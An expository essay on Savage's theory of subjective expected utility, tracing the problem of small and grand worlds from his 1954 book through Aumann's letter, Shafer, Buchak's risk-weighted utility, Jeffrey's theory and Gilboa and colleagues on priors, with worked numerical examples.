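# Small worlds, grand worlds and the limits of subjective expected utility

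## 1954: Savage's warning and his construction of small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage (1972) laid down postulates for consistent choice under uncertainty and proved that a person who satisfies them acts as if maximising expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the person values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the person's own probabilities. Savage considered how anyone could use this result in two places. Section 2.5 contains his now often quoted warning about the very large number of plans a person would have to examine, and his suggestion that people work instead in "small worlds", simplified problems cut out of a much larger one. In section 5.5 he tried to work out, with some mathematics, when a small world gives the same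 answers as the complete problem, which he called the grand world. That mathematics deals with a separate problem, which the warning doesn't mention, that the worth of a prize can depend on the event the person is betting on.

### The omelette and the two proverbs

Savage introduces his scheme with the example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth beside it that may be rotten. A state is a way the world might be, whatever the cook decides to do, and here there are two: the sixth egg is good, or it is rotten. The cook can choose among three acts, and a consequence is whatever happens to the cook for a given act and state.

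| Act | If the sixth egg is good | If it is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | five-egg omelette |

Savage then anticipates two complaints about the table. First, the cook may not know whether one rotten egg ruins an omelette. Savage answers that there are then four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would ruin the omelette. Second, a spoiled omelette may force a further decision about breakfast. In that case "break it into the bowl" is too coarse, and the table needs separate rows for plans such as breaking the egg and falling back on toast, or breaking it and falling back on a restaurant. Savage thinks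 both answers work quite generally, though both make the table bigger. Carried through, they turn what one would ordinarily call a series of decisions into a single choice, made now, of a plan that covers every contingency. He points out that statisticians already have a professional reason to think this way, since a researcher who gathers data with no idea how to analyse them has not looked far enough ahead.

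Savage attached the proverb "Look before you leap" to this way of deciding, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" to its rival. Taken to its extreme, the first would require a person to consider every conceivable policy for the rest of their life, in its smallest details and against every unknown state of the world, and choose one today. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task "is not even remotely resembled by human possibility", not because the person might regret the plan if things turned out otherwise than expected. He added that even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess on this principle is "utterly beyond our power", after one has already limited the states and acts as narrowly as is reasonable.

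Counting the possible plans shows why chess is on the list. White has 20 possible opening moves, and Black has 20 replies. A plan for White's first two moves must specify an opening move and an answer to each of the 20 replies. If White has about 20 answers to choose from each time, there are about 20²¹ such plans, or 2 × 10²⁷. The sure-thing principle, Savage's rule that a preference between two acts depends only on the states in which they differ, reduces the work to about 8,000 lines of play because it lets a player settle each branch separately. But the number of lines grows by a factor of twenty or more with every further move by either side, and games run to dozens of moves.

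Savage's ideal person would not have this difficulty. He cannot be uncertain about anything that logic alone settles, so he knows every digit of π and whether White can force a win at chess. Thinking also takes him no time or effort. Savage granted that it would be more realistic to treat deliberation as another act that takes time and effort, and to let the person decide how much of it to do. He had not explored the idea carefully, but he suspected that any formal attempt would end in "fruitless and endless regression", presumably because the person would then have to decide how long to spend deciding how long to deliberate.

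Savage's son, writing in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), takes the remark about picnics and chess to mean that the axioms yield optimal choices only in small worlds. The economist Ken Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, uses the proverbs to sort situations into small worlds, where one can always look before leaping, and large ones, where one cannot. Savage's own wording differs slightly from both. He treats a small world more as something a person makes than as a kind of situation. A person makes one by "artificially confining attention" to a problem so reduced that looking before leaping becomes feasible, which is what Savage means by crossing a bridge when one comes to it. He could therefore call the "Look before you leap" principle "preposterous if carried to extremes" and in the same sentence keep it as the proper subject of the rest of his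 book.

Much then depends on how people choose their small worlds. Savage wrote, "I am unable to formulate criteria for selecting these small worlds", and he believed that the selection may be a matter of judgment and experience for which no complete and sharp principles exist. He found some reassurance in everyone's long practice at making the selection and in the fact that people mostly agree. That reassurance seems fairly weak, since people can agree on the same bad simplification. He promised to return to the question and did so in section 5.5.

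### Cutting a small world out of the grand one

A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 2¹² = 4,096 possible states. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen can work with two states, and "the brown egg is rotten" then stands for 2,048 states of the larger world. Savage stressed that the smaller world comes from neglecting distinctions between states, not from leaving states out, so a small world in his sense is coarse but still covers every possibility in the larger one. His construction does not deal with possibilities that nobody has thought of, because it starts from a complete list of states and then groups them.

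Savage saw no harm in principle in using the larger of two worlds, and he was tempted to adopt one enormous world, the entire past, present and future history of the universe, once and for all. His main objection was that this description is vague, and he doubted that anyone could make it precise without losing the universality that made it attractive. Smaller worlds fitted to particular problems are also easier to work with.

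Section 5.5 nevertheless begins with the grand situation. Under the idealisation that had guided the book so far, Savage wrote, "a person has only one decision to make in his whole life", namely how to live. (A footnote adds that this applies from whatever point a person becomes mature enough to make such a choice.) He called the concept highly unrealistic and said that he would discuss this grand situation "tongue in cheek". But he also admitted that any claim to realism his theory could make rested on the idea that some everyday decisions "recapitulate in microcosm the mechanism of the idealized grand decision".

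Savage's example is a man named Jones, who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money and go without a car. The usual analysis treats these as three sure enjoyments, and Jones picks the one he likes best. Savage thought this may do well enough in some contexts, but he showed that it leaves out a lot. The convertible is fragile, and its advantages outweigh this only if Jones can arrange the long holiday he hopes for in a warm, scenic part of the country. If an illness in the family is about to cause a financial emergency, he should not buy a car. If he fears extensive inflation, he will be glad to have his money in a car or almost any other durable thing. The value of each seemingly definite outcome therefore depends on uncertain future events. Savage even said that a consequence in the strict sense, a sure experience of the person deciding,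 is an idealisation that "can perhaps never be well approximated".

He drew the obvious conclusion and built it into his definitions. Suppose that Jones now has to choose among lottery tickets, each of which will bring him the sedan, the convertible, a thousand dollars or nothing. The small world that describes this choice has two ingredients:

- Its states are groups of grand-world states. Together the groups cover the grand world without overlapping, so they form a partition of it.
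- Its consequences are grand-world acts, finitely many of them. "Winning the sedan" is a rule that attaches some ultimate outcome to every complete state of the world, including the ones with illness and the ones with inflation.

A small-world act, such as holding a particular ticket, assigns one of these prizes to each small-world state. Each small-world act corresponds to exactly one grand-world act. To work out what the grand-world act yields in a complete state of the world, one finds the group that state belongs to, the prize the ticket pays in that group, and what that prize is worth in that complete state. Jones prefers one ticket to another exactly when he prefers the first ticket's grand-world act to the second's. Savage noticed that this is still a simplification, since a cash prize is an opportunity to choose among many purchases. He let the best of those purchases stand in for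 the prize, which he considered good enough for a first attempt.

### Which postulates survive

Savage then asked when a small world built this way is fit for use. It has to satisfy all seven of his postulates, its probabilities have to equal the grand-world probabilities of the same events, and the grand-world expected utility of each prize has to serve as that prize's utility. He called a small world that meets all three conditions a microcosm, and one that satisfies the postulates but whose probabilities or utilities may differ a pseudo-microcosm. He assumed that the grand world satisfies the postulates and checked what the small world inherits.

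| Postulate | What Savage requires of the person | In a small world |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Preferences between acts are complete and transitive | Holds automatically |
| P2 | A preference between two acts depends only on the states in which they differ | Holds automatically |
| P3 | Learning that some event obtains never changes the ranking of two consequences | Can fail |
| P4 | Which of two events the person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize | Can fail, except when there are at most two prizes |
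| P5 | The person strictly prefers some consequence to some other | Can fail |
| P6 | The states divide into events so slight that altering an act on any one of them leaves a strict preference standing | Can fail, and does fail if the states are finite in number |
| P7 | The sure-thing principle extends to acts with infinitely many consequences | Holds automatically, because there are only finitely many prizes |

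P1 and P2 carry over because small-world preferences are grand-world preferences between unfolded acts, and two tickets that agree outside some event unfold into acts that also agree outside it. P5 is a weak requirement, since it excludes only problems in which all the prizes are equally good, and those are hardly worth studying.

The trouble starts with P3, and Savage had already met this problem earlier in the book, when he first defended the postulate. Before a picnic, a person with money for only one of them must choose between a bathing suit and a tennis racket. He prefers the bathing suit, but would reverse the choice on learning that the picnic will not be near water. If owning the racket and owning the suit are consequences, P3 is false. Savage replied that the real consequences are instead things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach fiddling with a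 new racket while the friends swim. Once they are described that fully, learning where the picnic takes place no longer changes their ranking. This reply is always available in the grand world, at least in principle, but not in a small world, where the prizes are by construction things like bathing suits and rackets, whose worth depends on how everything else turns out.

P6 raises a more technical problem because it requires infinitely many small-world states. A small world containing only "inflation" and "no inflation" therefore violates it. Savage's remedy, which he had used when he introduced the postulate, is to add a coin that the person can toss as often as he likes. Long sequences of heads and tails divide the states as finely as P6 requires.

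Savage thought that devices of this sort could enlarge almost any small world into a pseudo-microcosm "without overwhelming difficulty". He referred back to an earlier argument, in which he had proposed to find out which of two eggs a person thinks more likely to be good by offering a dollar for a correct guess. The experimenters would in any case swap the person's eggs for two guaranteed to be good. This removes the person's own stake in the eggs, so the dollar is worth the same to him whichever egg is rotten, but no similar swap could remove his stake in inflation.

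### How the probability can go wrong

Suppose, then, that a small world does satisfy all seven postulates. What probabilities will the person's choices reveal, and are they the right ones? Savage's answer takes only a few lines of algebra. Write P for the person's grand-world probability, E(h) for the grand-world expected utility of a prize h, and E(h | B) for the same average taken only over the states in which the event B obtains. Take two prizes, g and h, of which h is the better on average. To bet on B is to hold a ticket that pays h if B obtains and g if it does not. The expected utility of that ticket is

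E(h | B) P(B) + E(g | not-B) P(not-B) = E(g) + E(h − g | B) P(B).

The right-hand side describes the ticket as the prize g for certain, plus the extra worth of h over g in the states where B obtains. Since E(g) is the same whichever event one bets on, the person ranks all such bets by the last term alone. Dividing that term by E(h − g), so that the figure for the whole world comes to 1, gives

Q(B) = E(h − g | B) P(B) / E(h − g).

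Q meets the requirements for a probability. It is never negative, because under P3 h cannot be worse than g within any event, and the values for two events that do not overlap add up to the value for their union. Savage had also proved that under P1 to P6 only one probability can agree with a person's ranking of bets. So an observer who inferred Jones's probabilities from his choices would get Q, and so would Jones if he questioned himself by Savage's method.

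The utilities behave much better. By P4 the person arrives at the same Q whichever pair of prizes he bets with, so for any two prizes the extra worth of one over the other within B, multiplied by P(B), equals its overall extra worth multiplied by Q(B). Putting this into the expected utility of an arbitrary ticket and collecting terms, one finds

expected utility of the ticket = the sum, over all prizes k, of E(k) × Q(the ticket pays k).

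The utility of a prize in the small world is therefore its expected utility in the grand world. This holds in every pseudo-microcosm, whether or not its probabilities match those of the grand world, and Savage found it "somewhat surprising".

It also means that Jones makes no mistakes as long as he stays inside the small world, because Q together with these utilities reproduces his true ranking of every ticket. Mistakes arise when somebody takes Q for a degree of belief and uses it outside the small world, or brings a real degree of belief into the small world from outside.

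Some numbers make this concrete. Let Jones's probability of high inflation be 0.3, and let the sedan be worth 20 utiles (units of utility) more to him than the thousand dollars if there is inflation and 5 utiles more if there is not. On average the sedan is then ahead by 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 utiles, and

Q(inflation) = (20 × 0.3) / 9.5 = 6 / 9.5 ≈ 0.63.

Jones thinks inflation unlikely and bets as if he thought it likely. Offered one ticket that pays the sedan under inflation and the cash otherwise, and another that pays the sedan without inflation and the cash otherwise, he takes the inflation ticket, which adds 6 utiles to the value of the cash against 3.5 for its rival. He is quite right to do so, since a car is most useful to him when money is losing its value. (Two states are too few for P6, so strictly the example needs a finely divided lottery alongside, say a spinner whose reading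 has no bearing on prices or on the worth of the prizes. The figure for inflation stays the same.)

Suppose an adviser knows that Jones puts the probability of inflation at 0.3 and that the sedan is worth, on average, 9.5 utiles more to him than the cash. She multiplies this difference by each ticket's probability of winning, values the inflation ticket at 2.85 utiles above the cash and its rival at 6.65, and recommends the wrong one. An observer who infers a probability of 0.63 from Jones's choices can also go wrong by using it in another problem. If a bet gains Jones 10 utiles with inflation and loses him 10 without it, whatever form the winnings take, the observer would calculate an average gain of 2.6 utiles, but by Jones's own beliefs the bet has an average loss of 4.

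P4 offers some protection against this distortion, although Savage did not spell it out. Suppose there is a third prize, worth 12 utiles more to Jones than the cash whether or not prices rise. A ticket that pays this prize under inflation adds 3.6 utiles to the cash, and a ticket that pays it without inflation adds 8.4. So Jones bets on inflation when the sedan is at stake and against inflation when the new prize is. This violates P4, and he can notice the violation without considering the grand world. The distortion stays hidden only if the differences in utility between the prizes all vary with the event in the same proportion, or if there are only two prizes, in which case P4 holds automatically.

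Savage's mathematical example has the proportionality built in. The grand world is a square with sides of length 1, a state is a point (x, y) in the square, and the probability of a region is its area. The small world distinguishes points only by x, so its states are the vertical lines. The prizes are nothing at all and a few multiples of a single prize h, whose worth can vary from point to point but is always positive. The density of Q at each x is then the average worth of h along the line at x divided by its average worth over the whole square.

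Savage left h general. In a simple case, the prize is worth x at the point (x, y), so its value rises from 0 at the left edge of the square to 1 at the right. The left edge, where the prize is worth nothing, has no area. The average value over the square is 0.5, so the density of Q is x / 0.5 = 2x. The left half of the square has probability 0.5 under P, but its probability under Q is the area under the line 2x between 0 and 0.5, which is 0.25. Someone who considers the two halves equally likely will therefore bet as though the right half were three times as likely as the left, and will be indifferent between the two sides only when the dividing line is at about x = 0.71. Since every prize is a multiple of the same h, no one can detect the difference between Q and P by comparing bets within the small world. For Q to agree with P, the density would have to equal 1 at every x, which Savage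 said would "not at all typically be the case".

The formula for Q also shows what has to hold for the two to agree. Q(B) equals P(B) exactly when

E(h − g | B) = E(h − g),

that is, when learning that B obtains leaves the average advantage of one prize over the other where it was. A microcosm has to meet this condition for every pair of prizes and every event of positive probability. If the small world is already known to be a pseudo-microcosm, it is enough to check a single pair of prizes that differ in average worth. Jones fails the check, since the sedan's advantage is 20 utiles given inflation and 9.5 overall.

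Savage thought one could confidently assume the condition in some cases, and his example is a lottery with numbered tickets in a drum. The numbers drawn affect an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery, so a thousand dollars or a car is worth the same whichever numbers come up. The draw is statistically independent of everything that makes the prizes valuable, which implies the condition. The example is persuasive but easy, because the events for which people most want a probability, such as inflation or an illness in the family, often change what money and cars are worth to them.

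*Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) finds that independence is needed for more than the probabilities. Unless lotteries in different small worlds are probabilistically independent, Savage's axioms do not make it optimal to maximise expected utility in small worlds. The best rule is then nonlinear, and it includes as special cases several models that economists had proposed as rivals to expected utility. This is consistent with Savage's result about utilities, which covers only small worlds that satisfy P3 to P6, but it suggests that we should not assume a small world satisfies those postulates.

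### Savage's verdict

Savage called his own condition unsatisfactory because he saw no way to verify it "without taking the grand world much too seriously". To know whether the sedan's advantage over cash depends on inflation, Jones has to think through what sedans and cash would do for him in all sorts of complete futures, which is the work the small world was meant to spare him. Savage saw one possible way around this. If two of the prizes had a fixed worth in every state of the grand world, one better than the other, they would satisfy the condition automatically. In a small world that meets the seven postulates, those two prizes would be enough to guarantee that all its probabilities are right. But a prize of fixed worth is a consequence in the strict sense, which he had said one can perhaps never closely approximate. He credited a conversation with Francesco Brambilla with forcing the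 point into his "reluctant mind". Robert Aumann later raised a related objection in letters to him.

One response is to give up the comparison with the grand world. In *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, Modica (1991) argued that everyday decisions do not quite reproduce the grand one, so Savage's problem of matching the two never arises. On Modica's account, a person draws every distinction between states that he is aware of, rather than neglecting some he could have drawn, and suspects that there are others. Modica built this suspicion into the person's preferences. Savage's framework treats an act that pays x in every listed state as equivalent to x itself. Modica's person may value the two differently because the list may be incomplete, and the size of the difference measures how far he trusts his own model. This is a more natural picture of someone who never had a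 grand world to divide up, but it no longer offers the standard Savage had wanted from section 5.5, by which a small world's probabilities could be wrong.

Savage kept the comparison, but he thought it very unlikely that a small world with the wrong probabilities would actually fool anyone, and half apologised for this opinion. He offered no proof, and even about cases where one could safely assume the condition, he wrote that "formal analysis of the source of such security escapes me". The check that P4 provides supports his opinion to some extent when the prizes are many and varied, since the same distortion for all of them would be quite a coincidence, but not when there are only two. Savage did not treat the matter as settled. He wrote that his difficulty in defining a criterion that anyone could apply in practice was "to say the least, ground for caution".

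## 1971 to the 2010s: whether small-world answers hold in the grand world

Savage's only safeguard for a small world's probabilities was a pair of prizes whose value never varies. In January 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to him about a case where such prizes might not exist. The economist Jacques Drèze published the letter in 1987.

### A husband's bet

Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, imagined a man who loves his wife so much that life would be worth little to him without her. She is gravely ill and needs an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet on either her survival or the toss of a fair coin, and he wins a hundred dollars if he is right. He may well prefer to bet on her survival, although he thinks she is as likely to survive as he is to win the coin toss, because the money would mean so little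 to him if she died.

Suppose the hundred dollars would add 10 utiles to his life if she lives and 1 if she dies. The bet on her survival then adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 utiles on average. The bet on the coin adds only 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75, because she dies in half of the cases where he wins. An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets, using Savage's formula for Q, would conclude that he gives her a 91% chance of survival.

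So far this resembles the case of Jones and inflation, but it is harder to repair. If money is worth nothing to a widower, the husband prefers a hundred dollars to nothing but becomes indifferent on learning that his wife has died, which P3 forbids. Savage's usual remedy was to describe the consequences more fully, as "a hundred dollars and a living wife" and "a hundred dollars and no wife". This removes the conflict with P3. But Savage's theory ranks consequences by ranking constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. The husband must therefore rank an act that gives him a hundred dollars and a living wife in every state, including the states in which she dies during the operation.

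Savage answered later that month. He agreed that the difficulty was serious, but said that he could contemplate the lady dying in the medical sense and yet being restored to her husband in good health. He was willing to accept some departure from common sense for a framework that could hold so many kinds of decision. This defence of the grand world is consistent, because nothing in the mathematics prevents a person from ranking impossible acts. But it does not help someone trying to learn the husband's real beliefs from his bets, which was the problem section 5.5 had left open.

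Savage had been uneasy about consequences for some years. *サヴェジ氏の未公表の後書について* (園, 2000), a Japanese commentary on Savage's papers at Yale, reproduced his draft, dated 1 June 1966, of an afterword for the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*. He never finished it, and the 1972 edition appeared without it. In the draft, Savage called the discussion of small worlds "particularly suggestive of room for improvement" and wrote that the technical notion of a consequence "may be an important weakness". He wrote that cash, a book, a meal or a trip are in effect lottery tickets, or better, tickets that admit their holder to a wide variety of games.

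The draft also replies to Drèze, who had argued in 1961 that the notion of a consequence was far more ambiguous than section 5.5 admitted. Drèze had also argued that acts and states cannot always be clearly separated, because a person can sometimes influence an event. Savage thought a suitable choice of language could always separate them without distorting the facts. The husband's choice of surgeon may affect whether his wife survives, but it cannot affect whether she is the sort of patient who would survive with one surgeon and die with the other, so he can use that as a state. This method separates acts from states, but it requires a longer list of states and does not solve the problem of impossible constant acts.

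None of this forced Savage to revise his theory in public. According to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, decision theorists had accepted the theory so quickly that he did not have to defend it, and he worked mostly on statistical questions until his sudden death in 1971.

Savage's theory requires a constant act for every consequence. Gaifman and Liu (2018) proved in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* that two constant acts of unequal worth are enough, so long as the theory assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Even this weaker assumption may fail for Aumann's husband, if his wife's death would take away the appeal of everything he could win.

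### Shafer: an analysis is an argument

Aumann and Savage both assumed that the husband had preferences, though they disagreed about how to write them down. The statistician Glenn Shafer doubted this assumption, at least for most people facing most hard decisions. By the time he examined the theory in *Savage Revisited* (Shafer 1986), three decades of experiments had shown that people often violate Savage's postulates. The standard reply was that these violations did not matter because Savage had described how people ought to choose. Shafer answered that Savage's argument for this norm depends heavily on assumptions that the experiments had refuted.

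Advising someone to bring their preferences into line with the postulates makes sense if those preferences already exist and contain a mistake. But if a person's answer depends on how the question is put, there may be nothing definite to correct. Shafer proposes instead that people construct their probabilities and preferences as they think about a problem, along with the small world in which they make these judgements. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares the person's problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance and may or may not be cogent.

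Savage's lottery with numbered tickets fits the comparison with a casino game almost perfectly. Jones's case fits less well because the chances of inflation aren't known, and the husband's case fits even less well. On Shafer's account, we should not expect one kind of argument to settle all three cases, and in some of them a different argument will be more convincing than an expected-utility calculation.

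A defender of Savage could accept a good deal of this. In the draft that 園 published, Savage considered the complaint that his theory credits people with more preferences than they could express in a lifetime. He replied that the choices a person has expressed need only be consistent with some complete system, and he thought it might be worthwhile to rebuild the theory on partial rankings. He also noted that in statistical problems, fairly little information about someone's preferences is often enough to find the best act or one close to it.

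That deals with gaps in a person's preferences, but not with framing. Suppose Jones pictures three sure enjoyments and picks the convertible, and on another day he pictures a family emergency and keeps his money. Each choice is consistent with some complete system, but the two are inconsistent with each other if only the picture in his mind has changed. Under the postulates, he must give up one of the choices, but they include no rule for deciding which picture to trust, and Savage didn't offer one either. I think Shafer's position is strongest here, although he too offers no rule for choosing between the frames, only the advice to ask how closely each resembles a game of chance.

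### When more detail reverses a choice

On Shafer's account, people have no ready-made grand-world preferences to compare with their small-world choices. The philosopher James Joyce kept the comparison, holding in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) that a small-world choice is rational only if the person would still make it in the grand world. Nobody can check this condition as stated, because that would require solving the grand-world problem. A weaker check is to add details one at a time and see whether the person's ranking of the options changes. If the ranking stays the same after several additions, that is some evidence that it is stable, but the test covers only the details the person thinks of.

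Joyce's condition is also relevant to theories other than Savage's. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) recounts Joyce's objection that David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would bring about, fails to apply to the small-world decisions people face in real life. The paper proposes a variant based on causal models to meet the objection.

Under expected utility, splitting an outcome into more detailed ones can reverse a choice only if the original outcome's utility differs from their probability-weighted average. Suppose a trip is equally likely to be poor, fair or splendid, and that these outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2 utiles. Its expected utility is 1. If the trip is poor or fair in bad weather and splendid in good weather, the traveller can merge the first two outcomes into "a trip in bad weather", with probability 2/3 and an average worth of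 1/2. The expected utility is still 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1. If staying at home is worth 1/2 for certain, he should travel under either description.

The sure-thing principle permits this shortcut. It lets the traveller judge the bad-weather branch without considering good weather, then replace the branch with a single figure. As long as that figure is the right average, splitting the branch again cannot change his choice. If he thinks only of the poor trip and enters 0 for bad weather, he values the trip at 2/3 instead of 1 and wrongly turns it down for an evening at home worth 0.8. More detail can also reveal a new act, such as taking a train home when it rains, which may reverse a choice even when every average was right.

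But the right average is the one within each branch, whereas a Savage small world gives each prize a single utility for all branches. Jones's overall figure for the sedan is therefore wrong once he considers inflation separately. Expected utility guarantees that a correct coarse description exists, but finding it may still take a good deal of grand-world thinking.

The branches of evidence also have to stay separate. In *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*, Borhani and Green (2018) considered a person who learns only the minimum numbers of heads and tails from two coin tosses. The report "at least one of each" is more specific than both "at least one head" and "at least one tail", so it lies on two branches at once. A palaeontologist who counts the skeletons of two human species in a valley likewise learns only a minimum for each species. Borhani and Green proved that when evidence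 overlaps in this way, a plan can satisfy a version of the sure-thing principle even though no assignment of probabilities and utilities fits it. If the evidence forms a tree, whose branches never rejoin, such an assignment always exists.

### The price of caring about risk

Some philosophers reject the sure-thing principle because it rules out a common attitude to risk. Their standard example is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. It can take the form of a lottery with a hundred tickets.

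| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |

Most people prefer A to B and C to D. But the sure-thing principle requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer D to C, because A and B differ only on the first eleven tickets, where A matches D and B matches C.

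Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends the common pattern with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. The theory starts with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible gain in utility, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's running example of a cautious person has r(p) = p². With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, one million and five million, the scores are 1 for A, 0.9901 for B, 0.02 for C and 0.0121 for D, so this person prefers A to B and C to D, as most people do.

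With r(p) = p², the trip is worth (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9 under the detailed description. The bad-weather branch on its own is an even chance of 0 or 1, worth (1/2)² = 1/4, so the simplified trip is worth 1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9. Staying at home is worth 1/2, so the cautious traveller goes if he considers three outcomes but stays if he considers two. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, used these figures for the trip's three outcomes to show that the theory's results depend on how finely one divides the outcomes.

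Rachael Briggs had already objected that people who follow Buchak's theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak's reply, *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, maintains that such people are still rational. Her theory applies to final outcomes, whose value depends on no further assumptions about the world, so on her view the two-outcome trip is a misdescription. Her position is coherent, since merging outcomes hides how widely they are spread, and her cautious person minds that spread. A review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists trouble in translating grand-world problems into small ones among the weaknesses her theory inherits from Savage, and adds that other theories share these weaknesses.

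Thoma and Weisberg reworked the Allais gambles using final outcomes. A million dollars is not a final outcome, because illness, lawsuits or good luck may follow it, so they replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the prize's utility and with a standard deviation of 0.2. The curve is narrow enough to make it nearly certain (probability above 0.9999997) that life without the million will go worse than one would normally expect life with it to go. Even so, with r(p) = p², gamble A now scores about 0.887 and B about 0.900, while C stays ahead of D. The cautious person no longer prefers A, because A is no longer a sure thing.

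Thoma and Weisberg then tried other powers of p, from 1 to 10, and found none that restored the common pattern at that standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the pattern returns for powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9, and at 0.19 only for some between 2.5 and 2.6. Those powers represent extreme attitudes to risk. Even someone with r(p) = p² refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. They also let the money reduce later risks, so that a richer life has a narrower curve, but this helped only for particular combinations of values. They allow that other curves or functions r may do better. Their more basic point does not depend on the bell curve, since nothing a person can choose today makes the rest of life certain.

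Buchak answered them in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). One possible defence, which Thoma and Weisberg also discuss, is to let people decide where their outcomes end. Edward McClennen had argued that anyone evaluating risks must set a horizon somewhere and leave what lies beyond it unanalysed. The traveller could then stop at two outcomes or at three, but his choice would depend on where he stopped. If he simplifies only because he lacks time, ordinary expected utility seems the better shortcut even by Buchak's standards. She accepts that, under some plausible assumptions, her theory and expected utility recommend nearly the same choices in the grand world, and expected utility gives the same answer in a small world whose outcomes are correctly averaged. In *Risk aversion and the long run* (2019), Thoma extended the argument to whole courses of action over time and again found that the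 two theories approximately agree.

### Jeffrey's theory without consequences

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the separate category of consequences and let people rank propositions, meaning anything that could be true or false. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theorem for deriving probabilities and utilities from such a ranking. In an unpublished draft, as 園 prints it, Savage calls the theory "particularly stimulating" and illustrates it by asking whether you would rather hear that it will not rain tomorrow or that someone has bet five dollars in your name on a certain horse.

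Jeffrey called the utility of a proposition its desirability. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

des(X or Y) = [P(X) des(X) + P(Y) des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The value of a coarse proposition is thus the average of the values of the finer ones it covers. Jones can value "sedan and inflation" separately from "sedan and no inflation", so the sedan need not have the same value in both cases. Aumann's husband no longer has to rank an act that gives him a living wife in the states where she dies, because that is a contradiction and the theory doesn't rank contradictions. He also doesn't need a list of ultimate consequences. In Bolker's version, every proposition divides into finer ones without end, so no level of description has to be the last. This assumption is in its own way as demanding as Savage's P6.

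Savage also noticed a cost, an indeterminacy in the probabilities, which he thought "apparently not very important". Set the desirability of a certain truth at 0, and for a suitable number c define

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + c des(X)) and des′(X) = des(X) / (1 + c des(X)).

These new figures rank every proposition as the old ones did. Suppose that, for Jones, inflation has probability 0.3 and desirability −7, and no inflation has probability 0.7 and desirability 3. With c = 0.05, the probability of inflation becomes 0.195 and its desirability about −10.8, and both versions fit all his preferences equally well. The factor 1 + c des(X) must stay positive, so in this example every proposition must have a desirability above −20. As with Savage's Q, the probability figure for an event mixes how likely it is with how much it matters. This mixing is impossible only if desirability has no upper or lower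 limit.

Joyce showed how to obtain unique probabilities for Jeffrey's theory by starting from both a person's preferences and their judgements about what is more probable. If the husband can say that his wife's survival is as likely as a coin landing heads, no one needs to infer that belief from his bets. This seems a sensible solution, though it gives up Savage's aim of inferring beliefs from choices alone.

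In Jeffrey's theory, a person's own acts are among the propositions to which he assigns probabilities. Some philosophers think he cannot assign probabilities to his acts while he is still deciding what to do. Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, argues that this dispute also raises a problem for those who use Savage-style theorems to explain what degrees of belief are, or to show that they should obey the laws of probability.

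Jeffrey's theory removes one difficulty with the small-world restriction, that of prizes whose worth depends on the event, provided that beliefs can come from something other than preferences. It also spares people from having to rank impossible acts, but a chess player who adopts it still has as many lines of play to examine. Its propositions don't include possibilities that nobody has thought of, and its averaging rule works equally well whether or not there are grounds for the prior, meaning the probabilities a person holds before new evidence arrives.

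## 2004 to 2012: Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler on priors without grounds

Savage worried that a small world's probabilities might differ from those of the grand world, but he assumed that the person had grand-world probabilities. The economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, asked where such probabilities could come from. They revised the paper several times before its publication in 2012, and put the case more briefly in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (2009). They concluded that a person can satisfy every postulate and still have irrational beliefs, and can reasonably violate some of them when there is too little information to choose a prior.

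Their target is a version of Bayesianism that they consider peculiar to economics. It has four parts:

- **Grand state space.** A state settles every uncertainty that could matter, including what causes what and how the person comes by information.
- **Prior probability.** The person has a single probability distribution over these states.
- **Bayesian updating.** On learning something, the person rules out the states that conflict with it and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
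- **Expected utility.** The person chooses the act with the highest expected utility under the updated probabilities.

Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists usually use "Bayesian" to mean only having a prior and updating it. Gilboa and his co-authors credit the game theorist John Harsanyi with much of the grand state space's popularity in economics. In 1967 and 1968 he showed how to treat a player's uncertainty about whether her opponent is altruistic exactly like uncertainty about which cards the opponent holds. After that, economists could add any neglected uncertainty to the states when someone pointed it out.

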